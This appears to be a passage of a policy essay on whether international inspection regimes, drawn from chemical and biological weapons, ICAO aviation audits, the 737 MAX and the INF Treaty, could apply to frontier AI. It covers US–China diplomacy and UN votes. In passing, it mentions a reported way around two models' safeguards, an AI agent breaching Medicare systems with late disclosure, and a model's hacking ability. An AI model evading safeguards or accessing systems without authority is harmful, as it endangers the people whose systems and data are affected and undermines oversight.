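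Since 2022 a working group of the Biological Weapons Convention has again been discussing how to verify compliance, along with scientific advice and help for poorer countries. It decides by consensus, so any one state can block a deal, and it is supposed to finish before the next review conference, due by the end of 2027. In CBW Magazine (2025), Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby argue that governments are unlikely to strengthen the treaty soon, but they want declarations, visits and inspections similar to those for chemical weapons when the chance comes. In September 2025 President Trump promised to lead an effort to enforce the ban with the help of an AI verification system, which someone would also need to check.

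### Auditing governments in aviation

Governments agreed in 1944 to set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that writes common safety standards. Finlay says these standards contributed to a dramatic fall in accident rates. Better engines, radar and training also helped, and nobody can say exactly how much of the fall was due to ICAO.

ICAO audits member states, not airlines or aircraft makers. Since 1999 it has checked whether each state has adequate laws, enough qualified inspectors and a working system for licensing pilots and airlines. Jurisdictional certification would copy this arrangement for AI. ICAO cannot fine a state, but it publishes serious safety concerns, and other governments can act on them.

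In 2015 ICAO published a warning about Thailand, whose regulator had not properly checked the airlines it licensed. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating. Thailand hired inspectors and checked its airlines again, and ICAO withdrew the warning in 2017. Careful Thai airlines suffered along with careless ones, but the regulator improved within about two years, and ICAO did not have to inspect any aircraft itself.

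A country usually accepts an aircraft design largely because the regulator in the manufacturer's home country has approved it. For Boeing, that regulator is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). If every country tested every aircraft from scratch, manufacturers would pay for the same work many times, and most countries don't have the engineers to do it. The arrangement works as long as the first regulator understands the designs it approves.

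### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor set off MCAS, software that pushed the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could push the nose down again after the pilots pulled it up.

The FAA had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing. About 1,500 employees paid by Boeing carried out or supported checks on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. By late 2016, the FAA had handed Boeing 79 of the 91 plans for showing that the aircraft met the rules, according to the US transport department's inspector general. Delegation was an old practice and made some sense because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best, but it left the FAA dependent on the company to point out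 what needed attention.

During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move part of the tail at a time, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. Boeing also extended the system to low speeds, where pilots have less time and height to recover. The company told some of the FAA's engineers about the wider use but not the FAA group that decided how much training pilots would need. That group agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Many pilots did not learn that the system existed until after the first crash.

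Boeing had a financial reason to keep the training short. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to compensate airlines. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

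Regulators that rely on one another can therefore pass on mistakes as easily as sound judgments. Ethiopia had relied on the FAA, some parts of the FAA had relied on others, and all of them had relied on Boeing. ICAO's auditors had rated the American system highly, but they check whether a regulator has the right laws, staff and procedures, not whether its engineers have understood a particular piece of software. In the Plover example, Chile would be in Ethiopia's position.

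After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. After the second crash, other regulators stopped waiting for the FAA. China grounded the aircraft the next day, the European Union a day later, and the United States the day after that.

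The aircraft stayed out of service in the United States for 20 months. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and to push the nose down only once each time it is triggered, and pilots now train for it in a simulator. A law of December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about such systems and gives the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf. European and Canadian regulators did their own reviews before letting the aircraft fly again. Experts from nine foreign regulators had also joined a review of how the FAA approved the design. They included specialists from China, so the United States let a rival examine its regulator's work on a leading American product, though only after 346 people had died.

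The reforms did not fix everything. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back four bolts. Nobody died, but the accident showed that the FAA was still missing problems inside Boeing's factories.

Under ICAO's standards, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the country where it was designed sends experts and information. This allowed Indonesia and Ethiopia to investigate a large American company with help from American officials. AI has no such rule, and Australia had no comparable right to OpenAI's records after the Medicare breach.

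### How the three compare

| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to firms | International inspectors visit declared plants | None | National regulators inspect, and ICAO audits the regulators |
| Protection of secrets | Managed access, escorts and erased drives | Industry's fears helped to sink the protocol | Design files stay mostly with the manufacturer and its own regulator |
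| Technical expertise | Full-time inspectors and a network of approved laboratories | A support office of about four people | Strong in a few countries, but mostly inside manufacturers |
| Penalties | Prosecution of firms at home; for states, lost votes or referral to the Security Council | A complaint to the Security Council | Grounded aircraft, lost routes and fines |
| Speed | Days to inspect a plant, 26 years to destroy the stockpiles | Six years of talks on inspections, without result | Three days to ground the MAX after the second crash, but more than four months after the first |

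Companies accepted international oversight more readily when refusing it would lose them business. Chemical firms wanted to keep their exports, and airlines need permission to land abroad. Penalties also worked best when governments could impose them without going through the Security Council, where Russia was able to shield Syria for years. Japan, for example, could refuse extra flights from Thailand on its own. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to make access to markets or chips depend on accepting oversight.

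Inspectors also did better when the question was narrow. A test can show whether a tank contains sarin, and a laboratory in another country can confirm the result. It is harder to establish whether a research project is meant for defence or attack, because the answer may depend on what somebody intends. Counting chips is closer to testing the tank, while judging whether a model will stay under control is closer to judging the project's purpose.

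Expertise mattered less than one might expect. The FAA had far more engineers than any AI safety institute has testers, but the people deciding on pilot training did not know the relevant fact. More specialists would help an AI overseer only if developers had to tell them about important changes and the specialists shared that information with one another.

Three cases, or four with nuclear safeguards, are too few to prove that copying these features would make AI oversight succeed, because five conditions that can each be present or absent combine in 32 ways. The regimes also differ in ways unrelated to their design. By the 1990s the American and Russian armed forces saw little use for chemical weapons, so both governments may have accepted inspectors because they had already decided to give the weapons up. Airlines lose passengers when aircraft crash, so they would want safe aircraft even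 without ICAO. AI developers face a different incentive, because a more capable model can bring in money for years before it harms anyone.

Failures are also easier to count in some fields than in others. Airliner crashes are widely reported, but the Soviet biological weapons programme might have stayed hidden for longer if Pasechnik had not defected, and other such programmes may have gone undetected.

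Syria offers a cleaner comparison, because the government changed while the country and the inspection agency stayed the same. Under Assad, most of the OPCW's questions remained unresolved after a decade. Within a year and a half of his fall, the agency had found dozens of the missing weapons, with much the same legal powers. But Syria's new rulers wanted to expose the government they had overthrown, and a government that hosts an AI developer would seldom have such a motive.

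## Whether the governments that host the developers will consent

Inspectors found Syria's hidden weapons because a new government wanted them to. An AI agency would need similar cooperation from the governments of the United States and China, which host nearly all the frontier developers. Neither country has to join a treaty, and either can veto a Security Council order. If both refused, the agency could still read system cards and test models sold elsewhere, but it would have no right to see developers' training logs.

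A government can consent to some forms of oversight and not others. It might agree to report incidents or compare testing methods but refuse to let foreign inspectors into a data centre. In 2026 the United States and China agreed in principle to warn each other of AI incidents, but neither has offered to admit inspectors.

### What the June directive showed

In June 2026 the US government became concerned about a reported way around the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It directed the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

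The episode suggests that Washington could make developers comply with an inspection treaty if it wanted to. If it can make a company cut off its customers worldwide, it could probably make one admit inspectors, although searches of private premises might need a new law. China has similar power over its developers and already regulates their algorithms and training data, as The Indian Express notes.

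The directive also shows how a host state may use this power when it acts alone. It targeted foreigners, and a Chilean hospital using Fable 5 would have been unable to check the evidence or appeal. An international body with access to Anthropic could at least have told Chile whether the safeguards had failed.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France convened the meeting during its Council presidency, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. The Council has discussed AI since 2023, but this was its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

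Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue briefed the members of the UN Security Council. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) reported that two Chinese developers would probably speak as well, but *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (dpa-AFX, 2026) mentions neither.

France argued that AI makes it easier to gain expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons. The Council did not declare this a threat to international peace, which it would have to do before imposing any measures. The meeting ended without an agreement or a common limit on the pace of development (RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*). The American delegate, Michael Kratsios, repeated that his government rejects global governance.

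### What China says it wants

China sounds friendlier to the UN. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that technology giants should accept regulation by law and oversight by the public. He also attacked "certain major Powers" for seeking "digital hegemony", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. In a speech on 24 November, he called the UN the main channel for governing technology and opposed using technological advantage to interfere in other states' internal affairs (Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026)).

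None of this commits China to opening a data centre to inspectors. Fu spoke mostly about access to technology, and in November he urged states not to put up technological barriers or define national security too broadly. Like the United States, China did not sign the September call by Finland and Norway to explore an international institution. Supporting the UN also requires little of China while Washington refuses to negotiate, because nobody is asking China to admit inspectors.

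China's concern for sovereignty does not rule out every inspection, since it has let international inspectors into its chemical plants for decades. It may worry more that limits on AI would preserve the American lead. When the two governments held talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American fears of runaway AI as almost theoretical and changed the subject to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, says Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap" (Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026)).

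Later that year the two countries nevertheless agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. That agreement has no inspectors, and each side relies on the other's word.

### The US–China warning channel

According to the Los Angeles Times, the Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks. It changed its mind in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals with its ability to break into computer systems.

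President Trump hosted President Xi Jinping in Washington on 24 September. The next day the White House announced a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both a day later but called the technology AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two texts, which are otherwise nearly the same. InfoCom points out that the White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

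Around 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). The two governments' direct alert channel for superintelligence incidents was still under development on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). They had also promised to exchange views by November, but neither appears to have published an account of an exchange.

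The planned US-China AI incident channel will depend on what the companies tell their own governments. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need rules requiring major developers to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one country warns the other. He thinks an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country is a likely trigger.

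OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for 29 days before it told Australia. If one of its agents broke into a Chinese hospital and the company kept quiet for as long, the US government would have nothing to report to China during that time. Even if the US warned China promptly, China would have only the US government's account of the accident and no right to check it. Other countries might not hear about it at all.

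The closest precedent is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It helped them avoid misunderstandings, but it gave neither side a right to inspect anything. They did not agree to let each other's inspectors monitor a missile factory until 1987.

### What the UN votes mean

The General Assembly created the Scientific Panel without a vote. But when it appointed the members in February 2026, the United States requested a vote and lost 117 to 2, joined only by Paraguay. The American delegate called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" (United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*).

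On 24 November, the Second Committee, where all member states discuss economic questions, was more divided over a Russian draft resolution that supported the Panel and the Dialogue and affirmed the UN's role in discussing non-military AI. The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)). Russian reports give 42 abstentions. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the draft's co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua.

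The result says little about how many governments want to oversee AI developers. The draft called for wider access to AI and opposed its monopolisation by a few countries and companies, according to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), but no published summary mentions inspections. Many of the objections were about procedure:

- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural.
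- The European Union said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process before governments had discussed the substance.
- Britain said the vote showed that the text lacked consensus.
- The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.
- Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next Dialogue.

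The 79 votes for Russia's draft are a poor measure of support for an inspection agency. Russia voted for the draft but wants each state to decide for itself how people keep control of AI. Norway voted against it, although two months earlier it had helped to launch the call for an institution that could "enable verification".

The draft goes to the full General Assembly in December. On 15 December the Assembly is also due to hold an informal meeting on responsible AI, to build support before the Global Dialogue in May 2027. Informal meetings can gauge opinion but don't adopt binding rules.

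The Bridgetown summit's call for talks on a risk framework and the Paris Call for AI Security, both from November, also defer the question of whether host governments will consent, and neither gives inspectors a right to enter a laboratory.

Singapore has proposed something firmer, a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested starting with comparable testing methods and reports of cross-border incidents, according to Biometric Update. A framework convention usually sets general duties and leaves stricter rules for its members to negotiate later. The United States and China could therefore join without first deciding whether to accept inspectors, which would make agreement easier but postpone the hardest question.

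Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to pursue all this. The General Assembly appoints the successor on the recommendation of the Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto a candidate. Four candidates presented themselves in April, and *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) still treated the choice as open on 11 November. One candidate, Rafael Grossi, runs the International Atomic Energy Agency, so he knows from experience how little inspectors can do without a government's permission.

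### When two rivals accepted inspectors

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. Each side let the other check:

1. The two governments exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and sites.
2. Inspectors visited the listed sites to compare what they found with the lists, and later watched the destruction.
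3. Each side could then make up to 20 short-notice visits a year, a number that fell over time. Inspectors gave at least 16 hours' notice of their arrival but named the site only after they had landed. The host then had nine hours to take them there.
4. Up to 30 inspectors could live beside one missile factory in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, and monitor what left it.

The Votkinsk factory made a permitted long-range missile that partly resembled a banned one, so American inspectors X-rayed some of the containers to see what was inside. AI inspectors would have a similar problem, because the same chips can run a permitted model or train a forbidden one.

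No UN body took part in these inspections. The two governments used their own staff and settled disputes in a joint commission. The inspectors also visited bases in seven allied countries, which had agreed to let them in. An AI agreement might need similar permission from countries such as Norway or Malaysia if American or Chinese companies trained models there.

Both sides had something to gain from the ban. American missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet targets within about ten minutes, and Soviet missiles threatened every capital in Western Europe. Each side also kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a few hidden missiles would not have decided a war. A complete ban was easier to check than a limit, because any banned missile that inspectors found after the deadline was a violation. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev also wanted to reduce the cost of the arms race and was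 more willing than his predecessors to admit foreign inspectors.

The United States had demanded inspections of any site at any time. When the Soviet Union began to accept intrusive inspections, the United States backed away from that demand, partly because it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own sensitive plants. An American government that complained about Chinese secrecy might have the same reservations if Chinese inspectors asked to visit OpenAI.

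The treaty's inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, and Trump had also complained that China, which never joined, could build as many such missiles as it liked. The treaty achieved its main purpose and held for about three decades, but it always depended on the consent of both governments.

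The US and Chinese governments both expect advanced AI to drive economic growth as well as military power, so neither sees it as a weapon it can give up. A secret training run might also matter far more than a few hidden missiles. The supply chain is harder to inspect too, because inspectors who wanted to monitor what leaves the factory, as they did at the Votkinsk missile plant, would need access to chip factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory.

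### How fear and verification could change the calculation

Consent depends partly on how much a government fears an unrestrained race and how likely it thinks its rival is to cheat. In an invented example, a government values an agreement at 300 points if its rival keeps it. If inspectors catch the rival cheating, the agreement ends and the government neither gains nor loses points. If the rival cheats undetected, the government loses 1,200 points.

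If the government thinks its rival is as likely to cheat as to comply, it should sign only if inspectors would catch at least 75 per cent of cheating. If a frightening event tripled the value of mutual restraint to 900 points, catching 25 per cent would be enough.

| Chance that the rival tries to cheat | Detection needed if restraint is worth 300 | Detection needed if restraint is worth 900 |
|---|---|---|
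| 10% | None | None |
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 80% | 94% | 81% |

Greater fear makes up for weak verification when distrust is moderate, but much less when a government is almost sure that its rival will cheat. Distrust between the United States and China may be close to the level in the bottom row, and nobody has shown that inspectors could find 81 per cent of secret training runs. Better inspection would also reduce distrust, because a rival that expects to be caught is less likely to cheat.

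A serious AI accident might get the US–China channel working within months without bringing inspectors into any laboratory. Governments responded to Chernobyl in a similar way. When the reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government announced the accident only after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. By September, governments had agreed on a convention requiring states to give early warning of such accidents, but four decades later there is still no compulsory international inspection of reactor safety.

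An accident could also make consent less likely. If an American model caused it, the US government might take control of the developer and classify its work. If nobody could tell whose model was responsible, the two governments might blame each other. The attack on Hugging Face had not softened Kratsios's opposition by the time he spoke to the Security Council.

Alarm about Mythos moved the White House faster than years of diplomacy had, and without a disaster. But fear of a model's power can also make a government want more of that power. Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the two countries can manage for now, VOA reports. A government has little reason to accept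 limits while it expects to win or catch up.

A secure way to check training runs would give both governments one less good excuse to refuse oversight. Joint trials on a few old chips would be a low-risk start, since neither side would have to reveal a current model. However, the American retreat from strict inspection in 1987 suggests that some governments demand it most loudly when they expect the other side to refuse.

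At the Security Council, Amodei pressed for better verification, and Altman pressed for common standards, faster incident reports and secure channels for sharing information about threats (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). These requests are more cautious than the 2023 proposal by OpenAI's leaders for an agency modelled on the IAEA.

American AI companies would have a commercial reason to support inspections that also covered their Chinese competitors. But unlike the chemical firms that backed the Chemical Weapons Convention, they would not lose exports if their country stayed out of an inspection agreement. They could create some pressure for one by inviting foreign evaluators, which would at least show whether such visits endanger their secrets.

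For the United States to join a formal treaty on AI, the president would need the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 to 5, with a popular Republican president behind it. Even when the Senate approves a treaty, Congress can limit how the United States complies. The law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention in the United States lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. A similar clause for an AI treaty could let a president keep inspectors out of the laboratories that other governments most wanted to see.
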